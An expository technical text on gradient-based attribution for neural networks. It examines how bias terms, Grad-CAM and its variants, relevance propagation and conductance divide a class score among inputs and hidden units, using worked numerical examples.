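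Srinivas and Fleuret solve this by keeping both the gradient for each input and the attribution of each bias. All of these are constant within a region, and together with the input they give back the score. However, the proof requires only one number besides the gradient. In the worked network, the gradient (3, −9) and the constant 8 already have both properties. Within a region, the biases of a deep network collapse to a constant, as in a linear model, although Srinivas and Fleuret object that they cannot. The constant differs between regions. The theorem is thus a good argument for reporting how much the biases contributed, but not for drawing that contribution as a heatmap.

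Another reviewer of the paper was not convinced that weak dependence is a desirable requirement, because it can make an explanation jump when a tiny change moves the picture from one region to the next. In the worked network, the parts of the score jumped at $x_2=1.25$, although the score itself changed smoothly.

A second reason to count biases is that gradients do not reflect some changes that completely alter a network's predictions. Adding 100 to the class bias for "impala" will probably make the network label every photograph an impala, but it leaves the gradient of every class score unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that gradient maps therefore fail a common sanity check that tests whether randomising a network's parameters changes the map. The full-gradient decomposition responds to any parameter that affects the function.

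### Who gets the credit when a unit is off

The earlier example of a function that goes flat, $f(x)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-x)$ with $a=b=1$, shows how counting biases changes an explanation. At $x=2$, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero credited the input with the whole score of 1. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer not to use a baseline because the attribution would depend on which one they chose. They assign 1 to the bias $a$ and 0 to the bias $b$.

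| $x$ | Score | Attribution of $x$ | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row sums correctly, but the input is attributed nothing at $x=0$ or $x=2$, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the score from 0 to 1. The change appears in the attribution of $b$, which went from −1 to 0 because the input switched the unit off. The decomposition lists the terms that make up the score at one point, while integrated gradients accounts for a change from one point to another. Whether the input "mattered" at $x=2$ depends on whether a user wants to explain the score there or a change in the score.

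The sign of a bias attribution can also mislead. A reviewer gave the example $y=10-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-x)$. With $b=5$ and $x=2$, the output is 7, the sum of 10 from the constant, 2 from $x$ and −5 from $b$. Adding the attributions of $x$ and $b$ at the same position on a heatmap gives −3, which looks like evidence against the class, even though raising $x$ raises the output. Taking absolute values, as Srinivas and Fleuret do for their FullGrad map, removes the correct signs along with the wrong ones.

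The bias total is also not the same as the network's output for an empty picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that the full-gradient sum includes the contribution of the biases at zero input, so it differs from a sum that explains the change from a baseline. In the worked network, the inputs (0, 0) and (2, 1) both score 5, so the integrated gradients attributions for (2, 1) relative to a baseline of (0, 0) sum to zero. The biases contribute 5 at (0, 0) and 8 at (2, 1) because different units are on.

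### Where the information in a bias comes from

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) found in *Bias Also Matters* that the bias part of a network can classify pictures by itself. They trained networks with biases and wrote each one as $w\cdot x+b$ separately for every test picture. Because $b$ varies between pictures, it can help identify the class, which a stored constant could not do. They then measured the percentage of correct predictions from the whole sum, from $w\cdot x$ alone and from $b$ alone. The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in 10 classes.

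| Data set | Whole sum | Only $w\cdot x$ | Only $b$ | Trained without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 | 62.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 | 94.1 |

On CIFAR-10, $b$ alone gives 62.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It beats guessing because it changes with the photograph, which determines which units are on. Each unit that is on adds its bias to the class score, weighted by the layers above, so $b$ summarizes the on-off pattern. Networks trained without biases came within four points of networks with biases on all three data sets, so these figures do not show that biases hold information the network could not store elsewhere.

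The gradient determines where the bright spots appear in a bias heatmap. Within one channel the bias is a single repeated number, so multiplying it by the gradient changes only the gradient's scale and sign. Srinivas and Fleuret's printed formula for the FullGrad map removes even these effects by taking absolute values and rescaling each channel to run from 0 to 1. A channel with a bias of 0.01 therefore counts as much as one with a bias of 10, and the result is in effect a map of gradients at many layers.

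Merging batch normalisation into the convolution before it does not change the network's output. The signed total also stays the same, because the two layers' constants combine into one with the same effect. The FullGrad map may change, however. If the program lists the two constants separately, each produces the same map after rescaling, so the channel is counted twice instead of once.

### Returning the bias share to the pixels

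Wang and colleagues also wanted a heatmap with one number per pixel, so they pass the bias contribution back to the inputs. Their algorithm, bias back-propagation, starts with the bias of the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below. At each of those units, it adds the unit's own bias attribution to the share received from above and divides the total among the units below. The shares that reach the pixels sum to $b$ exactly.

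It is difficult to decide how to divide a unit's bias among its inputs. The first rule treats the bias as a correction that offsets the inputs' effects. It therefore assigns most of a negative bias to the inputs that raised the unit's value, and most of a positive bias to those that lowered it. A softmax converts the sizes of these effects into shares. Two further rules start from the contributions in the gradient part.

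In the worked network, the first rule divides the 8 into about 3.8 for $x_1$ and 4.2 for $x_2$. Adding gradient times input to these shares gives 9.8 and −4.8, which sum to 5. Reversing the rule, so that a negative bias goes to the inputs that pushed the unit down, changes the shares to 5.6 and 2.4, which still sum to 8. Both rules satisfy completeness, so it gives no reason to prefer one. The reasoning about offsets is sensible, but it doesn't follow from anything the network computes.

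On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues compared the strongest tenth of the pixels in each bias map with the gradient map. Depending on the rule, 55% to 59% of these pixels were missing from the gradient map. They take this as a sign that biases add complementary information. If the gradient map was also limited to its strongest tenth, about 90% would be missing by chance, so the two maps overlap far more than unrelated maps would, as expected if both depend on the same gradients.

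They also left out the biases of the first two, first four and first six layers of VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16. Biases in early layers mostly added noise, while those in later layers highlighted parts such as the head of a dog or a bird. In a test that turns one handwritten digit into another by masking pixels, bias back-propagation performed about as well as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The method is therefore workable, but none of these tests compares its division rule with an arbitrary one.

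### Moving the zero point

Everything so far has taken for granted that a network comes with a fixed division into activities and biases. It does not. In the worked network, $h_1$ is 1.5 for the input (2, 1). Suppose an engineer decides to measure this unit from 1.5 instead of from 0, and defines $h_1'=h_1-1.5$. To keep the network's output the same, the next layer needs new biases:

$$g_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1'-h_2+4),\quad g_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1'+h_2-2.5)$$

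The score and all the gradients are unchanged for every possible input. But $h_1'$ is now zero, so its contribution drops from 9 to 0.

| Quantity | $h_1$ measured from 0 | $h_1$ measured from 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input total | −3 | −3 |
| Bias total, first hidden layer | 6 | −3 |
| Activity total, first hidden layer | 3 | −6 |
| Bias total, second hidden layer | 3 | 12 |
| Bias of the score | −1 | −1 |
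| Score | 5 | 5 |

Both versions satisfy the identity. With a zero point of $m$, the activity total is $3-6m$, which can be any number. Whether the first hidden layer supports or opposes the class therefore depends on a choice that doesn't affect the network's output. Implementation invariance, which many attribution methods are designed to satisfy, requires networks that compute the same function to have identical attributions. The full-gradient decomposition lacks this property, as one of the NeurIPS reviewers suspected, because the 8 points from the biases move between layers.

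Zero is arguably the natural baseline for a hidden activation. A ReLU unit at zero is off and sends nothing to the next layer, and a plain stack of convolutions and ReLUs has no place for an extra constant after the ReLU. Doubling an activation and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the attribution unchanged. But a unit that is off can still contribute to the score, as in $a-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-x)$, where the score is highest when the unit is off.

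For pixels, not even this defence is available, because the zero of a pixel value is pure convention. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks for handwritten digits, one for pixels between 0 and 1 and one for pixels between −1 and 0. If the shift is $m$, the second network needs only a new first-layer bias:

$$b_2=b_1-w\cdot m$$

All other parameters were the same, and both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%. Their gradients were identical, but gradient times input produced different heatmaps for the same digit.

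Integrated gradients failed the same test with a baseline of zero but passed with a black image, because the value of black shifts with the input. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixels by a picture of a checked box instead of a constant, the black baseline failed too. For gradient times input, they chose a heatmap, a hand-drawn cat, and computed the shift that would produce it for a particular digit. One partial remedy they propose is to normalise the data in a standard way, which sets the zero point by convention.

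Counting the biases does not solve this problem in the worked network. It only makes the attributions add up to the score, although Grabska-Barwińska presents it as one way to address the problem. If we subtract 1 from both inputs, so that (2, 1) becomes (1, 0), and change the bias of $h_2$ from −1 to 1 to compensate, the input total goes from −3 to 3 and the attribution of the bias of $h_2$ goes from 3 to −3. The hidden activity attributions stay the same because the activations and their gradients don't change. This modestly favours explaining a hidden layer, because its heatmap doesn't depend on how the pixels are encoded.

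Batch normalisation causes the same problem inside the network, since subtracting a channel's mean is a shift of this kind. Take the channel from earlier, where normalisation turned $x$ into $0.5x-1$, and suppose that the score has a gradient of 2 with respect to the result. A value of $x=1.5$ becomes −0.25. Before the normalisation, the gradient is $0.5\times2=1$ and the contribution is $1.5\times1=1.5$. Afterwards, the contribution is $-0.25\times2=-0.5$, so the same evidence now counts against the class. A ReLU directly after the normalisation would set both contributions to zero and remove the conflict, but in ResNet-50 the last normalisation of each block leads to the skip addition, through which negative values can pass.

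### Deleting the biases

Grabska-Barwińska tested how much classifiers need their biases by setting them all to zero in more than 20 published ImageNet networks, including the constants hidden in batch normalisation. Most of the networks trained with batch normalisation stopped working. The six without it, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, were barely affected, and only one lost more than 1% in accuracy. She names CaffeNet as the exception in the main text but a version of Inception in the supplement.

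In the robust networks, deleting the biases multiplied all class scores by roughly the same factor, always below 1. This barely changed the ranking of the classes but lowered the confidence of the predictions. The biases in these networks therefore contribute to the scores but do little to separate one class from another.

Deleting the biases removes constants that every later layer was trained with, so the collapse of the other networks doesn't show that they need biases. Grabska-Barwińska therefore removed the biases gradually from VGG-16 and ResNet-50, shrinking them a little every 200 training steps while training each network to reproduce its original outputs. For ResNet-50, this included the stored means and learned offsets of batch normalisation, but not the stored variances or learned multipliers. VGG-16 recovered all of its performance and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99%, without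 any systematic search for the best training settings.

For the photograph of the gazelle, the original ResNet-50 gave "gazelle" a score of 18.3, but its activity totals differed widely from this score and were negative at many layers. The zero-bias version gave a score of 20.2, and its activity total was also 20.2 at every layer, as the identity requires. Large regions of the original heatmaps counted against the class. After retraining, the heatmaps matched the animal's position better at all depths.

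Grabska-Barwińska suspects that biases allow a network to use inverted units, which become less active as the evidence grows. Her example is a network that merely copies its input:

$$y=\tfrac{1}{w}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)-\tfrac{b}{w}$$

With $w=1$ and $b=0$, an input of 2 produces an activation of 2, which contributes 2 to the output. With $w=-1$ and $b=5$, the same input produces an activation of 3, which contributes −3, and a constant adds 5, so the output is again 2. The second version needs biases, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is zero for positive inputs. Inverted units like this would explain the negative regions, but this is still a hypothesis because she did not look for them in ResNet-50.

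### Does an exact sum make a better heatmap?

Grabska-Barwińska compared the maps of the original and zero-bias ResNet-50 using a perturbation test that removes the least important pixels first. Signed attribution maps from the zero-bias network did better in most layers. This advantage grew with depth but faded in the last two layers, which provide the best maps in both networks. Unsigned saliency maps improved little in any layer, and the best ones did not improve. In VGG-16, the maps before and after removing the biases had a correlation above 0.95 in every layer, so there was little to compare.

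She concludes that "completeness is not essential for interpretability". This seems right as practical advice for someone who wants to know where to look in a photograph. Mehri and colleagues found that leaving out every bias attribution made almost no difference for a transformer, which supports her conclusion.

The experiment does not support this as a general claim. At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the activity total lacks only the class's own bias, so the original map was already nearly complete. Removing the biases also changed the maps from the top two layers little, whereas in the first convolutional layer the correlation between old and new maps fell to about 0.3. The best maps therefore came from the layers where completeness could add the least.

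Retraining changed the weights as well as the biases, so the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the biases. If the hypothesis about inverted units is correct, the signed maps improved because the units now agree in sign, and an exact sum may not have contributed. Because VGG-16 was affected so little, the evidence rests on one retrained network.

The test uses only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so it could not detect a map that ranks regions correctly but assigns them the wrong number of points. Someone needs accurate numbers to say that the horns account for 6 of the gazelle's 20 points, or to find out why a network scores gazelle above impala. Grabska-Barwińska did not test whether the numbers are accurate, or whether people understand the network better with one kind of map. Class biases may also matter more for a classifier trained on unbalanced data, such as medical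 images in which a disease is rare, where they can encode how common each class is.

Theory gives another reason not to expect too much from completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a smooth enough model, any method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals gradient times input plus a remainder. The paper suggests that all such methods may share the known faults of gradient times input, such as its tendency to act as an edge detector.

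### Networks without biases from the start

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, trained ImageNet classifiers without biases instead of removing the biases after training. Without biases, AlexNet had the right class among its top five guesses for 78.5% of photographs, compared with 79.2% with biases. The figures were 90.3% and 90.4% for VGG-16, and 91.1% and 92.6% for a variant of ResNet-50. These small losses agree with what Grabska-Barwińska found by retraining. The smaller networks of Wang and colleagues lost more, about four percentage points on both CIFAR datasets, so the loss in accuracy is worth measuring for each model, as Hesse and colleagues recommend.

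Without bias terms, gradient times input and integrated gradients give the same attributions, at least for a zero baseline. Scaling the photograph switches no unit on or off, so integrated gradients averages the same gradient at every step, and one backward pass can replace about 128. Hesse and colleagues measured a relative difference between the two methods of 79% to 98% in ordinary networks and at most 1.2% in zero-bias networks, where the remaining difference is numerical error.

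The networks also became insensitive to contrast. When Hesse and colleagues multiplied the pixel values by 0.3, the zero-bias AlexNet gave the same predictions and the same heatmap apart from its scale, while the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply at low contrast. A network without biases also cannot cancel the input shift that Kindermans and colleagues used, so the zero point becomes part of the model. The drawback is that an all-zero image scores zero for every class.

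It is less clear whether the maps got better. On four tests that blur pixels in order of importance, gradient times input on the zero-bias AlexNet did as well as integrated gradients on the same network. Integrated gradients on the ordinary AlexNet scored better on all four, although scores from two different networks are not strictly comparable. Hesse and colleagues did not include gradient times input on the ordinary AlexNet in this comparison, which would have shown most directly how removing the biases affects the maps.

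More recent work has concentrated on B-cos networks, a design from 2022 that drops the biases and also replaces the usual linear unit. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) describes the aim as getting rid of the term $b(x)$ in Srinivas and Fleuret's decomposition, so that the matrix $W(x)$ carries the whole computation. A B-cos unit computes

$$f(x)=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w\cdot x$$

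where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $B$ is a fixed number, at least 1. If $B$ is above 1, the unit responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights. Take $B=2$ and $\hat w=(1,0)$. The input (5, 0) gives 5. The input (3, 4), which has the same length but a cosine of 0.6, gives only $0.6\times3=1.8$.

Here too, different explanations can sum exactly to the same output. B-cos networks treat the cosine as a fixed factor, so for the input (3, 4), the first entry gets 1.8 and the second gets 0. Multiplying the true gradient by the input gives 2.95 and −1.15, which also sum to 1.8. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the design to networks that process graphs, supports the first split. It argues that B-cos networks learn to solve their task by aligning their weights with their inputs, which makes the entries of the sum meaningful. A ReLU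 network has a similar exact sum, but its weights for a given input generally have no such interpretation.

Engineers do not have to train such networks from scratch. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts existing language models, and cites earlier work in which converted models needed much less training than B-cos models trained from scratch and had equally faithful explanations. For image classifiers, *FaCT* (2025) extends the exact sum to hidden layers. It rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned patterns, called concepts, using an encoder that also has no biases. The concepts' contributions then add up to the class score at whichever layer the user chooses, much as the activity totals did in the zero-bias ResNet-50.

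Other current work on hidden units keeps the biases but does not always require completeness. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses both activation times gradient, which is not complete, and a version of integrated gradients for hidden units, which is complete relative to a baseline. For all its pictures, it traces the contributions of hidden units back to the pixels with a plain gradient method, which is not complete, because integration would take too much computation.

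## Other ways of scoring hidden units: Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and conductance

Most hidden-layer heatmaps come from methods other than multiplying each activation by its own gradient. Grad-CAM, probably the most popular method for convolutional networks, multiplies all the activations in a channel by the channel's average gradient. Relevance propagation starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, working backward. Conductance adds up each unit's contribution as the input changes from a reference image to the actual one. In the first hidden layer of the small worked network, activation times gradient gives 9 for $h_1$ and −6 for $h_2$. Several of the other methods give different numbers, mostly because they treat the biases differently.

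The exact map, in which each cell is the sum over channels of activation times gradient, has several names. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, call it linear approximation. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, call it HiResCAM. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* calls the product for a single unit ActGrad. The cells sum to the class score minus the bias totals of the later layers, as long as no skip connection bypasses the layer.

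### One gradient per channel

Class activation maps work for networks that end in global average pooling and one fully connected layer. With $N$ positions and a class weight $w_{ck}$ for each channel $k$, the score is

$$f_c=\sum_k w_{ck}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{ij}h_{ijk}\Big)+b_c$$

The method shows $\sum_k w_{ck}h_{ijk}$ at each position, without averaging over positions. The mean of this map is $f_c-b_c$, so the map accounts for the whole class score except the class's own bias.

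Many networks have no single weight per channel. In VGG-16, three fully connected layers follow the last convolution, and the gradient of the score differs from one position to the next. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, uses the mean gradient as a substitute for the missing weight:

$$\alpha_k=\frac1N\sum_{ij}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial h_{ijk}},\qquad M_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k\,h_{ijk}\Big)$$

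The final ReLU removes the regions that count against the class.

Averaging the gradients can make Grad-CAM give its highest value to a position that has no influence on the score. Suppose one channel has activations (4, 1) and gradients (0, 2) at two positions. The exact map is (0, 2), with zero at the first position, but the mean gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM's map is (4, 1). Draelos and Carin trace this to the formula, in which each channel's term is a scaled copy of the activations, with all the signs kept or all reversed, whatever the gradients are at individual positions.

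The two maps also have different totals, 2 and 5. Before the ReLU, the relation is

$$\sum_{ij}M_{ij}=A^{h,l}-N\sum_k\mathrm{cov}_k$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_k$ is the covariance between gradient and activation over the positions of channel $k$. In the example it is −1.5, which gives $2+2\times1.5=5$. Grad-CAM therefore has the right total only if the covariances cancel across channels or are all zero.

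If only global average pooling and a linear layer follow the chosen layer, the gradient is $w_{ck}/N$ at every position, so it equals its spatial average. Draelos and Carin prove that class activation maps, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are then the same apart from a constant factor. The choice among them therefore makes no difference at the last block of ResNet-50, and experiments at that layer cannot distinguish them. The choice does matter for VGG-16 and for earlier layers of both networks, where Grad-CAM's maps are often poor.

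Even where the maps agree, the final ReLU sets any negative values to zero, and the map then no longer adds up to the class score. If two cells hold 3 and −1 and the class bias is zero, the score is 2, but the rectified map adds up to 3.

### HiResCAM, LayerCAM and NormGrad

Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM to remove the averaging. They prove that it is faithful for networks with a single fully connected layer after the last convolution. In these networks the gradient is the weight, so the products in the map are the terms that the network adds up to get the score. They offer no guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16.

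That is a little too cautious. If the score does not depend on a position, its gradient there is zero, so HiResCAM leaves it blank at any layer of any network. The sum is also still exact once the later bias totals are added. But with the extra layers, a unit's attribution need not match the effect of removing the unit. In the worked network, setting $h_1$ to zero lowers the score from 5 to 0, although its attribution is 9. As $h_1$ falls to zero, $g_1$ switches off before the whole loss has taken effect, and $g_2$ switches on.

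The experiments in the paper are less convincing than the proof. Draelos and Carin measure the distance between each map and the locations the network used, for two networks and the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. They use the HiResCAM map as the record of those locations, so HiResCAM's distance is 0 by construction. Grad-CAM's distance ranges from 0.63 to 3.03. The selected chest scans are more informative, because in them Grad-CAM makes it look as if a network found lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs.

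People may nevertheless prefer the less accurate map, because a smooth blob that covers a whole dog looks like a good explanation even if the network only used the head. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps and collected 3,750 answers. For most classes, the workers found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the object than HiResCAM's. For dogs, they called Grad-CAM's highlight the bigger one 71% of the time and HiResCAM's 14%.

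LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, also keeps the gradient at each position, but sets negative gradients to zero:

$$M_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial h_{ijk}}\Big)h_{ijk}\Big)$$

LayerCAM is meant to give usable maps at many layers, which Jiang and colleagues then merge to locate objects more precisely. It drops negative evidence before adding up the channels, whereas HiResCAM with a final ReLU drops it afterwards. If one channel contributes 5 at some position and another contributes −4, LayerCAM shows 5 and HiResCAM shows 1. The LayerCAM map therefore sums to only the positive contributions to the activity total, which can be far above the score.

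NormGrad, the method of Rebuffi and colleagues, replaces the sum over channels with a product of two vector lengths. If $g$ is the vector of gradients at one position, with one entry per channel, and $h$ is the vector of activations there, the score is $\|g\|\,\|h\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squares. A selective version multiplies the vectors entry by entry, discards the negative products and takes the length of what remains. The table compares the methods at a position with two channels, activations (3, 4) and gradients (4, −3).

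| Method | Value at the position | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact map, HiResCAM | sum of activation times gradient | 12 − 12 = 0 |
| LayerCAM | the same sum with positive gradients only | 12 |
| Selective NormGrad | length of the positive products | 12 |
| NormGrad | length of gradients times length of activations | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Plain gradient | largest absolute gradient | 4 |

A zero in the exact map can mean that there is no evidence at a position or that strong evidence for and against the class cancels. NormGrad distinguishes the two cases, and its value is never smaller than the absolute value of the exact map. But it loses the sign, and Rebuffi and colleagues concede that the basic version is less specific to the class than other methods.

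### Extract and aggregate

NormGrad comes from a two-phase method by Rebuffi and colleagues that measures how much each position in an image would change the network's parameters in one training step. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so the gradient for these weights is a sum over positions. The extraction phase keeps the terms of this sum separate, and the aggregation phase turns each term into a single number for the heatmap.

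The term at position $u$ depends on the kind of layer. For a bias, it is the list of gradients $g_u$. For a layer that multiplies each channel by a learned factor, it is the list of each channel's gradient times its activation. For a convolution, it is a table of the products of every entry of $g_u$ with every activation in the input window. The table's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) equals the length of $g_u$ times the length of the list of activations, which explains NormGrad's formula.

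Rebuffi and colleagues apply the scheme anywhere in a network by imagining an extra layer that changes nothing, such as one that adds a bias of 0 or multiplies by a scale of 1. This layer is only used to derive the formulas and doesn't have to be built. Using the bias layer and taking the largest absolute value gives the gradient map, while using the scaling layer and taking a plain sum gives the exact map. Grad-CAM averages over positions before the aggregation begins, so it fits the scheme only where global average pooling follows the layer.

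With the imaginary scaling layer, the earlier scaling argument also applies to hidden layers. Multiplying the whole first hidden layer of the worked network by a factor $s$ near 1 changes the score to $3s+2$, where 3 is the layer's activity total and 2 is the contribution of the later biases.

One difference matters for anyone who wants to add up the numbers. Rebuffi and colleagues derive their formulas for the gradient of the training loss, $-\log P_c$, instead of the class score. That gradient is

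$$\sum_j P_j\nabla f_j-\nabla f_c$$

This gradient has the opposite sign to $\nabla f_c$, depends on every other class, and becomes small when the network's confidence is high. Its products with the activations do not sum to the class score, even in a network without biases. Replacing it with $\nabla f_c$ makes the plain sum give the exact map again.

### Seeing through walls

The error in the two-position example also occurs in realistic networks. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built networks that cannot use part of the image and checked whether the heatmaps still highlighted that part.

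They first prove a theorem about a simple network with one convolution, max-pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights are zero for the lower half of the pooled grid, so the network is blind to that half. The other weights are random, as they are before training. With more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM value at every position, including those in the blind half, has a positive lower bound that grows with the brightness of the corresponding image patch. The result depends on the final ReLU. With random weights, the sum before the ReLU is negative as often as positive, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the average is above zero. The theorem proves that Grad-CAM can highlight blind regions, but not that it will do so in a trained network.

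Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet. They removed the last max-pooling layer and fixed at zero the weights connecting the lower 9 of the 14 rows of the last grid to the first fully connected layer. Each cell in the upper five rows depends on a large window of pixels, so much of the picture below those rows still influences the output. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, have no influence. The network's top prediction was correct for 66.5% of the validation pictures, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

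Each test picture shows one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind part. One set of 100 pictures was made by joining pieces of two photographs, and another 100 came from an image generator. Taimeskhanov and colleagues scored each heatmap by dividing the Euclidean norm of its blind part by that of the whole map and scaling the result to run from 0 to 100. A uniform map would score 49.

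| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Three further variants scored between 20.8 and 32.7. All the methods that failed give each channel a single weight for the whole grid, though they choose it differently. Score-CAM doesn't use gradients, so the failure comes from the single weight, not the gradient. HiResCAM scored zero because the gradient is zero behind the wall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues left LayerCAM for future work. Its formula also multiplies by the gradient at each position, so it should be blank behind the wall too, as should NormGrad.

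HiResCAM made a different error in this test. Its enlarged map was blank over 61% of the picture, although only 24% was hidden from the network. The map is correct for the 14×14 grid, but enlarging it makes it misleading about the pixels, because the cells just above the wall respond to pixels below them and the enlarged map shows their contributions at the cells' own location.

### Passing the score down

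Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share again, and so on down to the pixels. The basic rule divides a share in proportion to what each lower unit added to the value of the upper one:

$$R^{l-1}_{k'}=\sum_k\frac{w^l_{kk'}\,h^{l-1}_{k'}}{z^l_k}\,R^l_k,\qquad z^l_k=\sum_{k'}w^l_{kk'}\,h^{l-1}_{k'}+b^l_k$$

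In the worked network, the score is $5=6+0-1$, where the 6 comes from $g_1$ and the −1 from the bias. So $g_1$ receives 6/5 of 5, which is 6. The value of $g_1$ is $2=3-2+1$, where the 3 comes from $h_1$, the −2 from $h_2$ and the 1 from the bias. So $h_1$ receives 3/2 of 6, which is 9, and $h_2$ receives −2/2 of 6, which is −6.

These are the same numbers that activation times gradient gave, as is always the case in a ReLU network. Suppose the relevance of every unit in layer $l$ is $h^l_k\,\partial f_c/\partial h^l_k$. For an active unit, $h^l_k$ equals $z^l_k$, so dividing the relevance by $z^l_k$ leaves the gradient. An inactive unit has zero relevance and contributes nothing. The rule then multiplies each lower activation by the sum of weights times gradients over the active units. By the chain rule, this sum is the gradient with respect to that lower activation, so the result is again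 activation times gradient. The assumption holds at the top of the network, so it holds for every layer below.

The basic rule assigns a share of the relevance to the biases at each step and doesn't pass that share further back. In the example, the biases receive −1 and 3, the same totals as before, so the rule conserves relevance only if we count the biases' shares. A common variant adds a small number $\epsilon$ to the absolute value of the denominator to avoid dividing by values close to zero. This variant also loses some relevance that isn't assigned to any unit or bias. With $\epsilon=0.5$, an unusually large value, the results in the example shrink to about 6.5 and −4.4.

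Draelos and Carin repeat a known result that extends the link to other activation functions. The $\epsilon$ rule equals gradient times input if the backward pass replaces each activation function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the ratio equals the slope, which is 1 or 0. For SiLU at $z=1$, the ratio is 0.731, which is the gate that LibraGrad holds constant.

Other relevance rules count only positive contributions. In the version without biases, each lower unit's share is its positive contribution divided by the sum of all positive contributions. All 5 points of the score then go to $g_1$, because $g_2$ is off and the rule ignores the bias. From $g_1$, all 5 go to $h_1$, because $h_2$ lowered $g_1$. The result is (5, 0), which sums to the whole score.

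The positive-only rule leaves no remainder because it includes the biases in the units' shares. Its scores also don't show that the class score would rise to 11 without $h_2$. If the bias of $g_1$ is raised from 1 to 2, the class score rises from 5 to 8, and the rule now gives $h_1$ 8 points, although neither its activation nor its effect on the score has changed. Activation times gradient still gives 9 and −6 and assigns the extra 3 to the bias. The positive-only rule is also undefined when a bias alone keeps a unit on. For the input (0, 0), $h_1$ is 0.5 because of its bias, so the rule would have to divide its relevance between two inputs that contributed nothing.

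Rebuffi and colleagues point out that excitation backprop uses the same backward rule as one variant of relevance propagation, and that DeepLIFT is equivalent to relevance propagation if the reference activation is zero throughout the network.

### Conductance

Conductance carries integrated gradients over to hidden units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a unit as the part of the integrated gradients, taken along the straight line from a baseline picture $x'$ to the picture $x$, that flows through the unit:

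$$\mathrm{Cond}_k=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline $x'$ to 1 at the image $x$, and both derivatives are evaluated at $x'+\alpha(x-x')$. The conductances of the units in a layer sum to $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$.

In the worked network, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (2, 1). The gradient of the score with respect to $h_1$ is 6 along the whole line between them, and $h_1$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so its conductance is $6\times1=6$. The gradient for $h_2$ is −3, and $h_2$ rises from 0 to 2, so its conductance is −6. The integral also shows how much of each input's credit passes through each unit.

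| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 12 | −4 | 8 |
| $x_2$ | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| Conductance | 6 | −6 | 0 |

The total is zero because the score is 5 at both the baseline and the input. Conductance attributes 3 fewer points to $h_1$ than activation times gradient does. Those points come from the activation of 0.5 that $h_1$ already has at the baseline because of its bias. Conductance counts them, along with the contributions of the later biases, as part of the baseline's score.

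Dhamdhere and colleagues give two reasons to prefer conductance to activation times gradient. The first is saturation, as in the earlier example $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which goes flat. When the score has stopped responding to a unit, activation times gradient assigns that unit zero, while conductance also counts the part of the line from the baseline to the input where the score was still rising.

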